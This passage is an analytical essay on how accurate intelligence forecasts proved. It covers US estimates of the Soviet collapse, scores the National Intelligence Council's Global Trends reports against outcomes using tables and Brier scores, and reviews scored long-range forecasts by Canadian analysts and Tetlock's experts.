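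By November 1990 all the agencies were pessimistic. They wrote that the old Communist order was "in its death throes", but that its remaining powers, together with limited reforms, would probably keep the whole system from disintegrating in the coming year. They expected Gorbachev to still be president a year later, and he was, though he resigned the following month. They considered a coup the least likely form of military intervention.

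The CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis went further in its April 1991 memorandum, "The Soviet Cauldron". The National Security Council had asked for the memorandum, and the office did not fully coordinate it with others. It described conditions in which hardliners might act "with or without Gorbachev". In May the office predicted that, within a year, much power would shift to the republics unless a traditionalist coup prevented it. Hardliners attempted a coup in August, the day before a treaty making that shift was due to be signed.

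The agencies did less well at predicting what would follow. In September 1991 they declared the Soviet Union dead, but Fischer notes that they still did not envisage the fifteen separate countries that emerged three months later.

### Who wrote the defence

MacEachin, a former head of the Office of Soviet Analysis, was judging work he had supervised, and the CIA published his monograph. Berkowitz had begun his career at the CIA. According to a footnote in Fischer's collection, the agency had also paid for the Harvard case study that first drew on many of the papers. Richelson was an outside scholar who had requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA connections are a reason to check the defence's quotations against the full texts, though they don't make the defence wrong.

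MacEachin's claim is narrower than the title of Berkowitz and Richelson's article. He set out to show that the CIA had reported the economic decline and growing instability, and he concedes that it did not forecast the timing or form of the breakup as inevitable. He argues that nobody could have done so, because the result depended on accidents and personal decisions. Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, might have lived longer, or the party might have chosen the Moscow party chief, Viktor Grishin, to succeed him. Boris Yeltsin might have lost the Russian election that put him in a position to resist the coup.

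This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the CIA should have predicted in 1985 that the Soviet Union would be gone by 1991. A confident forecast might have been a lucky guess. But the same argument limits the credit the agency can claim. MacEachin writes that conditions made it inevitable "that something would happen", which would have been true whether the Soviet Union reformed, turned to repression or fell apart.

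His own testimony to Congress in late 1988 is also awkward for him. He said the CIA had "never really looked at the Soviet Union as a political entity" in which pressure for a political transformation was building. Even if such a study had existed, he said, the agency could not have published it, and "people would have been calling for my head". The papers he later reprinted show that analysts had studied discontent, corruption and ethnic tension in some detail but had been much slower to ask whether these could bring down the political system.

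### Testing the claims at three horizons

Berkowitz and Richelson divide the task of foreseeing the collapse into three parts: detecting long-range decline, anticipating the political crisis, and warning that the end was near. Berkowitz, in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* (2008), sets the time horizons for these at roughly five to ten years, one to five years, and a year or less, respectively. He judges the overall record "generally good and sometimes outstanding".

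In their longest-range analysis, the agencies clearly detected the Soviet decline. Turner denied this in 1991, when he wrote of the "enormity of this failure" and said he had never heard a suggestion from the agencies that numerous Soviets recognized a systemic economic problem. Yet CIA testimony at each of his four annual hearings from 1977 to 1980 included statements that Soviet leaders were aware of the problems. Moynihan kept quoting Turner's passage until 2003, but Berkowitz found no instance of Moynihan quoting an intelligence paper.

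But detecting decline is different from foreseeing collapse. Kontorovich, who had accused Western specialists of missing the Soviet slowdown, pointed out that poor economic performance is common, while the peacetime collapse of a political system is rare. When the agencies addressed collapse directly in 1985, they ruled it out for the foreseeable future.

Berkowitz and Richelson defend that judgment by observing that its five-year period ended just before the Soviet Union did. The defense fails because the agencies had forecast no *challenge* to the Kremlin's system of control. Five years later, they were describing the old order's death throes, the party had given up its legal monopoly on power, and several republics had declared independence or sovereignty.

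The verdict on the middle horizon depends on which texts the reviewer counts. CIA analysts were warning of serious instability by the spring of 1989, but that November most of the agencies still thought the turmoil was manageable. Turner wrote that even if individual analysts had been more prescient, the view that mattered was "the corporate view", because it was the one that reached the president.

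He was only partly right, because dissents reached the president too. Helgerson's dissent appeared among the key judgments at the front of the estimate. According to Gates, the CIA's pessimism had already led the White House to create a secret group in September 1989 to plan for the fall of Gorbachev's government. Condoleezza Rice, then the National Security Council's director for Soviet affairs, chaired the group.

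The agencies left other disagreements out of the joint estimates. In April 1986 MacEachin's office calculated that spending on new strategic weapons would have to grow by 11 percent a year to support even the lowest Soviet strategic force in a forthcoming estimate, and by 13 percent to support the highest. The office argued that such growth would wreck Gorbachev's plan to modernize industry unless he made large cuts in conventional forces. A reviewer therefore needs both the joint estimates and the CIA papers to distinguish what CIA analysts understood from what the government as a whole had concluded.

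The CIA gave good warning just before the coup attempt of August 1991. On 17 August Gates, by then deputy national security adviser, handed President Bush a briefing in which the CIA warned that "the danger is growing that hardliners will precipitate large-scale violence". The plotters acted the next day. Gates counted this as a warning because the CIA had explained why hardliners would need to act before the treaty signing on 20 August, but Bush recalled that he had "no specific information on what might happen or when".

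Analysts had identified the motive for the coup and the deadline the plotters faced, but only a source among the plotters could have revealed their plan. Analysts had given much less warning that the coup's failure would end the Soviet state within months.

Berkowitz thinks officials felt surprised largely because they had chosen to support Gorbachev to the end, and he suggests that psychologists may be better placed than historians to explain it. That may explain the surprise in August 1991. But officials who had accepted the main judgment of the November 1989 estimate had a simpler reason to feel surprised, because that judgment had not warned them of a collapse.

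### How quotation changes the verdict

MacEachin quotes the 1985 estimate's sentence about a possible threat at some unforeseeable time, but omits its forecast that nothing would challenge Kremlin control for five years. A reader who saw only his excerpt would think the agencies had issued a cautious warning, while one who saw only the omitted forecast would think they had noticed nothing. MacEachin does reprint a judgment similar to the omitted forecast, from the CIA paper of April 1986.

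Berkowitz's article mistakenly presents the view of the most pessimistic agency, the CIA, as the view of all the agencies. To show that they considered the situation "essentially irretrievable" by the spring of 1989, he quotes a passage from what he calls "the 1989 NIE". It includes a warning that the fear and anger of the Soviet elite could lead to a coup or an assassination. His own note credits the passage to a CIA paper of April 1989, and the words about a coup also appear in the speculative CIA paper of that September. The agencies' joint estimate of November 1989 on the Soviet crisis reached a much more reassuring conclusion.

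Later accounts have also misrepresented the 1990 estimate. Berkowitz and Richelson quote its line that "the Soviet Union as we have known it is finished", but omit its forecast that the system would avoid complete disintegration. They also give its title as "Prospects for the Next Two Years", though it covered only one year. The agencies gave the hopeful "light at the end of the tunnel" scenario the same rough odds as anarchy and military intervention, but Fischer writes that they ranked it second in likelihood.

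These errors all favour the agencies. Critics usually erred by quoting no estimates at all. This was partly excusable before the CIA declassified the main papers in the mid-1990s, but the annual reports to Congress on the Soviet economy had been public all along.

### When a possibility counts as a forecast

Between 1987 and 1991 analysts mentioned Gorbachev's removal, resignation and assassination, as well as martial law, revolution, civil war and successful reform. The joint estimate of November 1989 alone contained five scenarios, ranging from a stable transition to democracy to a return to neo-Stalinism. Almost anything that happened would have resembled one of them, so the analysts deserve little credit for listing the right outcome, and their foresight is better judged by how likely they thought it was.

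Neither the main text of the November 1989 estimate nor Helgerson's dissent gave odds, so the ones used here are invented. Suppose the main text implied a 10 percent chance that Gorbachev would lose control within two years, and Helgerson's "significant chance" meant 35 percent. Since Gorbachev did lose control, the main text would have a Brier score of 0.81 and the dissent 0.42, where lower is better. Helgerson was clearly closer, but his forecast would still have scored worse than one of 50 percent.

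The 1990 estimate gave rough odds, but they are hard to score. The agencies put the chance of a coup much lower than 1 in 5. Reading that as 5 percent gives a Brier score (0 is perfect, 1 is worst) of about 0.90 if the failed attempt of August 1991 counts as a coup, and almost zero if only a successful one counts. The agencies gave their main scenario "close to even" odds, so no outcome could have shown much about the accuracy of that forecast.

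Hindsight makes both critics and defenders of the estimates more confident than they should be. Turner asked in 1991 why so many people had been "so insensitive to the inevitable", although little about the timing had been inevitable. A defender who knows the outcome can just as easily treat the 1979 remark about the Baltic republics and Ukraine as prophecy. The remark was one item in a paper about consumer goods, and there was no special reason at the time to think it would matter more than the rest.

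### What a fair test would have fixed in advance

A fair test would have begun in 1985 with separate questions about whether Gorbachev would lose office, the party would lose its monopoly on power, any republic would secede, and the union would dissolve. Each question would have needed a deadline, and the testers would have had to decide how to score a forecast that named the right event but the wrong date. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked in the title of a 1970 book whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and it dissolved in 1991.

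The testers would also have had to choose the texts before anyone knew which would prove accurate. They might have scored every joint estimate, with its dissents, separately from every CIA paper that went to the White House. Analysts would have had to give a probability for each question and update it at fixed intervals.

Finally, the test needed a benchmark for the agencies. Fischer thinks they were probably ahead of most outside analysis, but he does not systematically compare the two. Accuracy alone would not have been enough, because someone who predicted every January from 1951 to 1991 that the Soviet Union would survive the year would have been right forty times and wrong once. A better measure would be whether the agencies raised their estimated odds of a breakup earlier than outside experts did, without raising them just as readily for governments that survived.

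An accuracy review would also have to count false alarms. In November 1991 the agencies warned of the most significant civil disorder in the former Soviet Union since the Bolsheviks consolidated power, but it did not happen that winter.

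## The Global Trends reports after their target years

Anyone who wanted to check the Soviet estimates had to wait for the CIA to declassify them. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) wrote *Global Trends* for the public, so readers can compare each edition with events as soon as its target year has passed. Four of the seven target years now have:

| Published | Target year | How the authors described the future |
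|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2010 | The most likely consequences of current trends |
| 2000 | 2015 | Seven "drivers" of change, with four alternative futures in an appendix |
| 2004 | 2020 | Trends and scenarios, after seminars on five continents |
| 2008 | 2025 | "Relative certainties", "key uncertainties" and four fictional scenarios |
| 2012 | 2030 | Trends and "alternative worlds" |
| 2017 | 2035 | Global trends, with five-year forecasts for each region |
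| 2021 | 2040 | Broad forces, then five scenarios |

### From forecasts to scenarios

The first edition, *Global Trends 2010* (1997), grew out of conferences at the National Defense University in autumn 1996. Barry Lowenkron, an NIC official, was its main drafter. He and his colleagues set out to present "the most likely consequences" of global trends and usually wrote that something "will" happen. They did not try to forecast surprises, because they thought sharp breaks with the past were rare.

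The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) organized its forecast around drivers such as demography, technology and the role of the United States. The council had fairly high confidence in its judgments about population and natural resources, which mostly extended existing trends. It called its judgments about economic growth, governance and conflict more speculative, because they summarized expert opinion and depended on decisions that nobody had made yet. It also listed eight subjects that were "too tough to call", including the futures of China, Russia, India, Japan and the Middle East. Listing them was candid, but it left the report without judgments on much of what a new president would want to know.

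By 2008 the National Intelligence Council was sharing drafts over the internet and consulting hundreds of people. It described *Global Trends 2025* (2008) as "more a description of the factors likely to shape events than a prediction". Its scenarios are short pieces of fiction, such as a letter from the head of an Asian security organization and a page from a future president's diary. The report says that none of them was inevitable "or even necessarily likely".

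The four fictional scenarios are hard to score because detailed stories about a troubled world will probably contain something that resembles later news. In "October Surprise", written as a diary entry, a hurricane linked to climate change hits New York City and severely damages the stock exchange. Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York in October 2012, and the exchange closed for two days. A generous reviewer could count this as a hit, but the exchange was not severely damaged, and the scenario had no stated probability. In another scenario, China and India fight over access to vital resources. Their soldiers did fight a deadly clash in 2020, but over a disputed border.

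### How the council reviewed itself

The NIC first reassessed its forecasts in 2000, after its officials had spent four years presenting the first edition at briefings and conferences, where audiences challenged it. The officials conceded that they had not foreseen the financial crisis of 1997–98, and they gave more weight to globalization, governance and technology. They made these changes before any of the forecasts for 2010 had come due, so the accuracy of those forecasts could not yet be tested.

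The 2000 edition was probably too pessimistic about sub-Saharan Africa. It was gloomier than the first edition because of AIDS and continuing conflict, and it predicted that most countries there would miss out on rapid growth. The region's total output then grew by about 5 percent a year until 2015, more than twice as fast as in the 1990s.

Before starting on the 2012 edition, the NIC commissioned an academic study of the first four and held a conference on the results. The council's own account, the National Intelligence Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, does not name the academics or explain how they compared the forecasts with events. The Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, a review of the 2012 edition, noted that the full study was not available. By the council's account, the academics had six main criticisms:

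- The authors had assumed that the United States would remain central, and had not examined how other powers would respond if it declined or firmly reasserted itself.
- They had described the rise of groups other than states without making clear how much power states would keep.
- They had correctly foreseen the direction of change ("China up, Russia down") but tended to underestimate its speed.
- They had stressed continuity over crises, though less so in the 2008 edition.
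- They had neglected ideology, including small shifts in belief that people might not call an ideology at all.
- They had said too little about second- and third-order consequences, which war games might help to reveal.

The finding about speed fits China well. In 2008 the NIC wrote that, if trends continued, China would have the world's second-largest economy by 2025. China overtook Japan for second place in 2010.

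The "Russia down" forecast is more doubtful. When the academics wrote, at most one of the four target years had arrived, so much of their verdict was provisional, as were the verdicts of the validity studies in the 1950s. The Russian economy had already grown strongly for most of the 2000s. The 2000 edition also forecast that by 2015 Russia would be unable to project significant military power with conventional forces. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in September 2015 it began a bombing campaign in Syria that helped keep Bashar al-Assad in power for another nine years.

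Getting the direction right is also a low standard. Random guesses of "up" or "down" would be right about half the time, and China's direction was already clear by 1997 because its economy had been growing fast for almost twenty years.

Work on *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, also began with a review of the earlier editions, according to the National Intelligence Council's introduction. Like *Global Trends 2015*, published in 2000, the report separated trends that could be projected with some confidence from matters that depended on human choices.

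### Eight forecasts and what happened

A reviewer who already knows the outcomes can easily pick forecasts to suit an argument, so it helps to set a rule first. The rule here is to use each edition's most definite forecast about oil or energy supply and its most definite forecast about the world economy. The two from 2004 are given as the council summarized them in 2008. The outcomes are rounded from World Bank, International Monetary Fund and energy industry statistics.

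| Edition | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | World income per head grows by over 2% a year to 2010 | About 1.8% at market exchange rates, about 2.6% after adjusting for local prices | Undecidable |
| 1997 | By 2010 the world needs extra oil roughly equal to OPEC's output, then 27–30 million barrels a day | Demand rose by about 15 million | Wrong |
| 2000 | World growth returns to the levels of the 1960s and early 1970s, about 5% a year | About 3% | Wrong |
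| 2000 | Oil demand rises from 75 million barrels a day to more than 100 million in 2015 | About 95 million | Wrong |
| 2004 | Strong world growth to 2020, absent major shocks | The 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic | Undecidable |
| 2004 | Energy supplies in the ground are sufficient to meet demand | They were | Right |
| 2008 | Largest economies in 2025, in order: US, China, India, Japan, Germany, UK, France, Russia | Germany was third at market exchange rates, and China first after adjusting for local prices | Wrong |
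| 2008 | Oil production outside OPEC does not keep up with demand | It grew at least as much as demand by 2025 | Wrong |

One forecast was right, five were wrong, and two cannot be judged either way. Whether the income forecast was right depends on how one compares output across countries, a choice that also caused problems for the CIA's estimates of the Soviet economy. The 2004 growth forecast depended on a condition that was not met.

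Some of the verdicts are debatable. A forecast of just over 100 million barrels of oil a day was only about 5 percent above the actual level in 2015. But the world was already using about 75 million at the time of the forecast, and the predicted increase was at least a quarter too high. Smith had raised this problem when he asked how far a count must be from 500 missiles before the forecast is wrong.

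The ranking of economies is better than the verdict on it suggests. It placed China and India among the top three at a time when India was not yet in the top ten at market exchange rates. But it contradicts a statement on the same page that China and India would overtake every economy except those of the United States and Japan, because the ranking has both ahead of Japan.

### Comparison with a straight line

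A reviewer can check whether the experts added anything by comparing their forecasts with those from a very simple rule. Under the rule used in this table, each quantity rises by as much as it did in the preceding period of the same length, except economic growth, which keeps the same average rate. The last two rows are additional forecasts from the energy chapter of the 2000 edition.

| Quantity | NIC forecast | Simple rule | Outcome |
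|---|---|---|---|
| Extra oil demand by 2010, million barrels a day | 27–30 | About 15 | About 15 |
| Oil demand in 2015, million barrels a day | More than 100 | About 94 | About 95 |
| World growth to 2015, per year | About 5% | About 3% | About 3% |
| Rise in natural gas use, 2000–2015 | More than 100% | About 30% | About 45% |
| Change in nuclear power output, 2000–2015 | None | Up about 40% | Almost none |

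The simple rule was more accurate in four cases out of five. The experts did better on nuclear power because they had a specific reason, not visible in the earlier figures, to expect output to depart from a straight-line trend. Many of the reactors that had raised output since 1985 had been ordered in the 1970s, and few countries were still ordering new ones.

The NIC also ranked economies more accurately than a forecast that assumed the 2008 order would last, which would have placed China behind Japan and left India out of the top eight. On oil production outside OPEC, the NIC's experts did not anticipate how much American companies would extract from shale. Past trends would have misled a forecaster too, because production outside OPEC had grown much more slowly than demand since the early 1990s.

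In a box on the failures of earlier forecasters, *Global Trends 2025* (2008) blamed experts who relied "largely on linear projections" and so missed the world wars and the Great Depression. Linear projections do miss such events, but in four of the five comparisons in the table, the experts expected more growth than a linear projection implied and were further from the outcome.

In the commissioned study, the academics judged that the NIC underestimated the speed of change. It did for China, but it expected too much change in oil, gas and world growth. These are only a few forecasts, and several are related, since faster economic growth would have raised demand for oil and gas. Still, they show that raising every forecast to allow for faster change would have been a mistake.

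### The pull of the present

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, told The Washington Times (2012) that the most common problem with long-range forecasts was that forecasters treated current conventional wisdom as a guide to the distant future. His example was the NIC's forecast of rapid world growth, issued at the end of the late-1990s boom.

The energy forecasts fit his explanation even better. In 2000, after years of mostly cheap oil, the NIC expected no substantial increase in real energy prices over the next fifteen years. In 2004 it still thought supplies in the ground were sufficient to meet demand. Oil passed $140 a barrel in July 2008, about five times its price in 2000. That November, the NIC described energy scarcity as a driving force in world politics. Shale production then grew rapidly, and oil prices collapsed in 2014.

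The NIC's forecast of American power changed sharply between 2004 and 2008. In 2004 it expected the United States to remain dominant and thought most major powers had given up on balancing it. In 2008, after the worst of the Iraq war and in the middle of a financial crisis, it expected a world of several major powers by 2025. The NIC called this the most dramatic difference between the two editions. It may have been learning from events, but a forecast for seventeen years ahead should not normally depend so much on the previous four years.

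*Global Trends 2015* was most accurate on population, as the NIC had expected in 2000. It forecast 7.2 billion people for 2015, and there were between 7.3 and 7.4 billion. But most of the people alive in 2015 had already been born by 2000, and the simple rule gives about 7.4 billion. According to *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* in World Politics Review, the NIC's 2021 edition expects 9.2 billion people in 2040, with two-thirds of them in cities, up from 56 percent.

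Global Trends 2010, published in 1997, forecast that about half the world's people would live in cities by 2010, compared with one-third at the time. The forecast was right by accident, because the share in 1997 was already about 45 percent and the report had predicted more than twice the change that took place. It also reported an expectation that Haiti's population would double in twenty years, but the population rose by about 40 percent.

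### Forecasts without odds

In 2012 Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, criticized the series in *Foreign Policy*. *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reprints part of their argument. Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could forecast fifteen to twenty years ahead much better than chance, but they thought the NIC could do a better job by attaching "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities" to possible futures.

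Predictions in the Global Trends reports range from the specific claim that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010 to the generic one that the world would be multipolar by 2025. A reviewer can check the first against news reports. To check the second, the reviewer would first have to decide how many powers a multipolar world has and how strong they must be. The 2008 edition also states that the international system will be "almost unrecognizable by 2025", a claim that readers can agree or disagree with almost regardless of what happened.

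The 1997 edition has several regional forecasts that are definite enough to check:

- In Iraq, Saddam Hussein "will be gone" by 2010. He was, because the United States invaded in 2003.
- In Mexico, the party that had governed since 1929 would lose its dominance. It lost the presidency in 2000.
- The next fifteen years would bring the "transformation of North Korea" and end military tension on the peninsula. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.
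- Moscow's loss of authority over Russia's regions would "not be easily reversed". Vladimir Putin reversed most of it within a few years of becoming president in 2000.

A fifth forecast, that a Palestinian state would exist in practice by 2010, cannot be judged right or wrong. The Palestinian Authority ran parts of the West Bank and Hamas ran Gaza, but Israel controlled most of their borders and much of the land.

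Two of the four decidable forecasts were right. How bad that is depends on what "will" meant. If it meant a 90 percent chance, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81 and 0.81, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.41. That is much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. If "will" meant a 60 percent chance, the score is 0.26, about the same as always answering 50 percent. It is impossible to tell from the text alone whether the forecasters were overconfident or wrote plainly about things they considered a little more likely than not.

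Odds would also have made the Iraq forecast easier to judge. Saddam would have turned 73 in 2010, he had many enemies, and Washington wanted him gone. A forecaster who put the chance of his departure at 70 percent for these reasons would have deserved some credit. But American policy brought about the outcome, so the forecast is weak evidence of an understanding of Iraqi politics.

Horowitz and Tetlock proposed that the NIC run experiments to find out whether it could make its forecasts more accurate. They would have recommended this even if they were 80 or 90 percent sure that no improvement was possible, because small gains matter when a government makes decisions worth billions of dollars. A $5 million programme that informed $50 billion of spending would pay for itself if better forecasts saved one dollar in every 10,000.

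*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, questioned whether accuracy was the right measure, since a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Smith raised the same objection. It matters for a forecast about North Korea, where American policy might have changed the outcome, but much less for forecasts of world population or gas consumption, which hardly depend on what officials in Washington read.

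Another concern in the reply was that better methods would give leaders an "unfounded sense of accuracy". Leaving out the odds does not avoid this, since readers then supply their own, as Kent's colleagues did with the Yugoslav estimate. The reply's best point is that policymakers already have their own views of the future and may get little from these reports. If so, Horowitz and Tetlock's calculation fails, because better forecasts improve decisions only if policymakers use them.

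### What the reports left out

Global Trends 2010 excluded surprises by design. One began in July 1997, when Thailand's currency collapsed and started a financial crisis that spread across East Asia. When the NIC reissued the report that November, it wrote that trends over the course of 1997 had "buttressed" its judgments, and it still expected Southeast Asia to remain among the fastest-growing regions. Southeast Asia's economy shrank sharply in 1998.

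*Global Trends 2015*, the second edition, came out nine months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. It described loose terrorist networks that relied less on state sponsors, and it expected unconventional methods, by states or by other groups, to characterize most threats to the "US homeland". The Washington Times is therefore too harsh when it calls the attacks the report's biggest miss and writes that it mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. The report did miss how soon such an attack could come and how much it would change American policy. Its forecast that major states would minimize their direct involvement in other countries' internal conflicts also fits poorly with the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

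The first edition, *Global Trends 2010*, did worse on this point. It predicted that "no country, no ideology, and no movement" would emerge on a global scale to threaten American interests by 2010. The United States spent the next decade fighting al-Qaeda in many countries, though one could argue that al-Qaeda was never strong enough to count as such a movement.

None of the first three editions predicted the financial crisis of 2008. *Global Trends 2015*, published in 2000, came closest. It warned of periodic global financial crises and said that a sustained American downturn would hurt everyone. But it expected such a downturn to start with foreigners losing confidence because of the trade deficit, whereas the actual crisis started with bad American mortgages. It also expected the world economy's ability to correct itself to remain strong. *Global Trends 2025*, published two months after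 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, correctly judged that government action would probably prevent an extended depression.

*Global Trends 2025*, published in 2008, included a box on a possible pandemic, and COVID-19 arrived within its forecast period. The report deserves some credit for raising the possibility, but it gave no probability, so readers had no reason to prepare for a pandemic ahead of the nuclear exchange, the democratic China or the rapid end of fossil fuels it also discussed.

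### The case for judging them as aids to thought

John Gannon, the NIC's chairman in 2000, called the second edition "a work-in-progress, a flexible framework for thinking about the future". The Wilson Center's *The U.S. National Intelligence Council's Global Trends 2015*, a collection of outside commentaries, quotes him and includes a reply from the NIC's acting chairman. In 2008 another chairman, Thomas Fingar, wrote that preparing the report was as important as the report itself. He and his colleagues hoped readers who disliked where events were heading would act to change them.

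By this standard, a forecast can succeed even if it turns out to be wrong. If governments had responded to the 2008 edition's warning about oil scarcity by investing in alternatives, they might have prevented the scarcity. The principle is sound, but it doesn't describe what happened with shale, which companies developed mainly because high prices made it profitable.

The defence that the reports were not predictions does not cover all four editions equally. The 1997 edition claimed to describe the most likely outcomes, so it is fair to check whether they occurred. Even in 2008, when the NIC disclaimed prediction, it printed a list of "relative certainties" and a ranking of economies. Some of the certainties have held up well. The United States is still the most powerful country, and economic power has continued to move towards Asia. Readers could reasonably have planned around such statements,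 so the NIC should be accountable for their accuracy.

Researchers could also test the claim that the reports improve thinking by giving an edition to one group of officials but not another, then comparing how well each group noticed change or adapted a plan. The 2008 edition cites only "anecdotal evidence" of the reports' influence and the translations and university courses that the previous edition inspired. This shows that people read the reports, but not that they made better decisions as a result.

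Some reviewers praised editions long before anyone could know how accurate they were. Defense Media Network's *Global Trends 2030* said the 2012 edition projected the future "extraordinarily well" when its target date was still eighteen years away. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) reviewed the 2004 edition in its target year and judged it "eerily prescient in some ways, and totally off in others". The results for the other editions are also mixed.

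The most thorough scholarly assessment covers the 2008 edition. James Wirtz and Roger George published it in *Political Science Quarterly* and discussed it with Gregory Treverton, a former NIC chairman, at an event described in the journal's *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022). They found that several analytical biases had shaped the forecasts. They also criticized scholars and intelligence officers for spending "relatively little time" on what makes such forecasts accurate or causes mistakes. George had himself spent thirty years at the CIA and served as a National Intelligence Officer.

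Treverton, the chairman of the National Intelligence Council (NIC), wrote in his letter introducing the 2017 edition that secrets were "not of much help in peering out beyond a year or two", which would explain why an intelligence agency has no great advantage in long-range forecasting. His point supports the NIC's decision to consult students, entrepreneurs and others outside government. It also means that a university or a private forecaster could compete with the NIC on nearly equal terms, which makes the lack of systematic comparison harder to excuse.

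The Hill's *National Intelligence Council report presents many questions, few answers* criticized the 2017 report for leaving out the role of the United States and making no recommendations. The commissioned study had called for more attention to the American role five years earlier. The lack of recommendations is easier to defend, because analysts who tell officials what to do may find it harder to report later that the policy is failing.

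### The end of the series

The closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, was part of a much larger reduction that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), her office had nearly 2,000 employees in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, and planned to keep about 1,300.

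In its fact sheet, ODNI objected that the draft of the next edition violated analytic standards and promoted an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The objection about priorities has no bearing on accuracy, since a forecast can contradict a president's priorities and still be right. The complaint about standards would matter more, but outsiders cannot judge it because the fact sheet gives no example from the draft.

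Gabbard also moved the NIC to her office's main campus and transferred some work on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats to the NIC and another part of her office. She directed the agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), to put near-term problems ahead of "long-term concepts". In 2012 IARPA was funding research by Horowitz, Tetlock and others on how to measure and improve the accuracy of forecasts.

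The editions with target years of 2030, 2035 and 2040 are still public. Earlier teams reviewed the old forecasts before writing new ones, but the group no longer exists, so checking these three will probably fall to outsiders.

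## Long-range forecasts that were scored in numbers

Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the National Intelligence Council to attach odds to its forecasts so that someone could score them. Researchers have scored several other large sets of forecasts. One set comes from a working intelligence office, but its forecasts reach only about a year ahead. The forecasts that reach ten years or more come from academic questionnaires and from published work on technology, population and the economy.

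### Canadian intelligence, up to a year ahead

From March 2005 to December 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat assigned numerical probabilities to their forecasts. They chose from nine values ranging from 0 to 10 out of 10, and these numbers appeared only in the internal versions of their reports. In one case, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

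*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by intelligence analysts after two outside specialists had looked up what happened. In 94 percent of the forecasts, the analysts' probability was on the right side of 50 percent. Their Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts were also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes could remove most of the remaining calibration error by reading "75 percent" as 90 percent and "90 percent" as certain.

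This is an excellent record, but the forecasts were not long-range. Mandel and Barnes sorted them into those that came due within six months and those that came due between six months and about a year.

They also scored only about half of the roughly 2,900 forecasts in the reports. They left out forecasts that were conditional, that used words such as "could" or "might" without a number, or that had unclear outcomes. Including those with unclear outcomes, with partial marks, raised the Brier score only to 0.090, and counting each "could" or "might" as 50 percent gave 0.097, so leaving out vague forecasts had not made the record look much better. Neither calculation included the conditional forecasts, as Smith would have expected.

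It is harder to tell how difficult the questions were. The benchmark of 0.240 depends partly on wording, because "the president will be re-elected" and "the president will not be re-elected" both counted as events. A forecaster who expected things to stay as they were might have done much better than 0.240, but Mandel and Barnes did not test this. Their larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. For instance, the analysts were just as accurate in the key judgments at the front of the reports. This is some evidence against the idea, though important questions can also be easy.

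### How "no change" can win

Predicting no change is a strong strategy when change is rare. Suppose three forecasters look at 40 alliances, four of which will break up within ten years. The first gives every alliance a zero chance of breaking up. The second gives 16 of them a 60 percent chance and the rest zero. The third does the same but picks only six.

| Forecaster | Break-ups flagged | False alarms | On the right side of 50% | Brier score |
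|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0 of 4 | 0 | 90% | 0.100 |
| Flags 16 alliances | 4 of 4 | 12 | 70% | 0.124 |
| Flags 6 alliances | 3 of 4 | 3 | 90% | 0.064 |

The first forecaster beats the second on both measures without giving any warnings. The first and third have the same percentage of forecasts on the right side of 50, although only the third gave readers any information. Their Brier scores differ, but a score of 0.100 would still look impressive to a reader who compared it with the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. A long-range score therefore means little unless it is compared with what "no change" would have scored on the same questions.

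### Nuclear weapons and borders, up to 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues made that comparison. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores. "Specialists" had made the subject part of their careers, and the generalists were well-educated people from other fields. The "true average" column shows the score for using the actual frequency of change as the forecast in every case, which nobody could have known in advance.

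| Brier scores | "No change" | True average | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups did better than a forecast of "no change" at 10 and 25 years, and the nuclear specialists did better than the generalists. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average chance of 72 percent to the countries that went on to test and 9 percent to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. When the specialists put the chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists, so they were not simply raising more alarms.

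Specialists in borders and secession did not have the advantage that nuclear specialists had. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the engineering needed for a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

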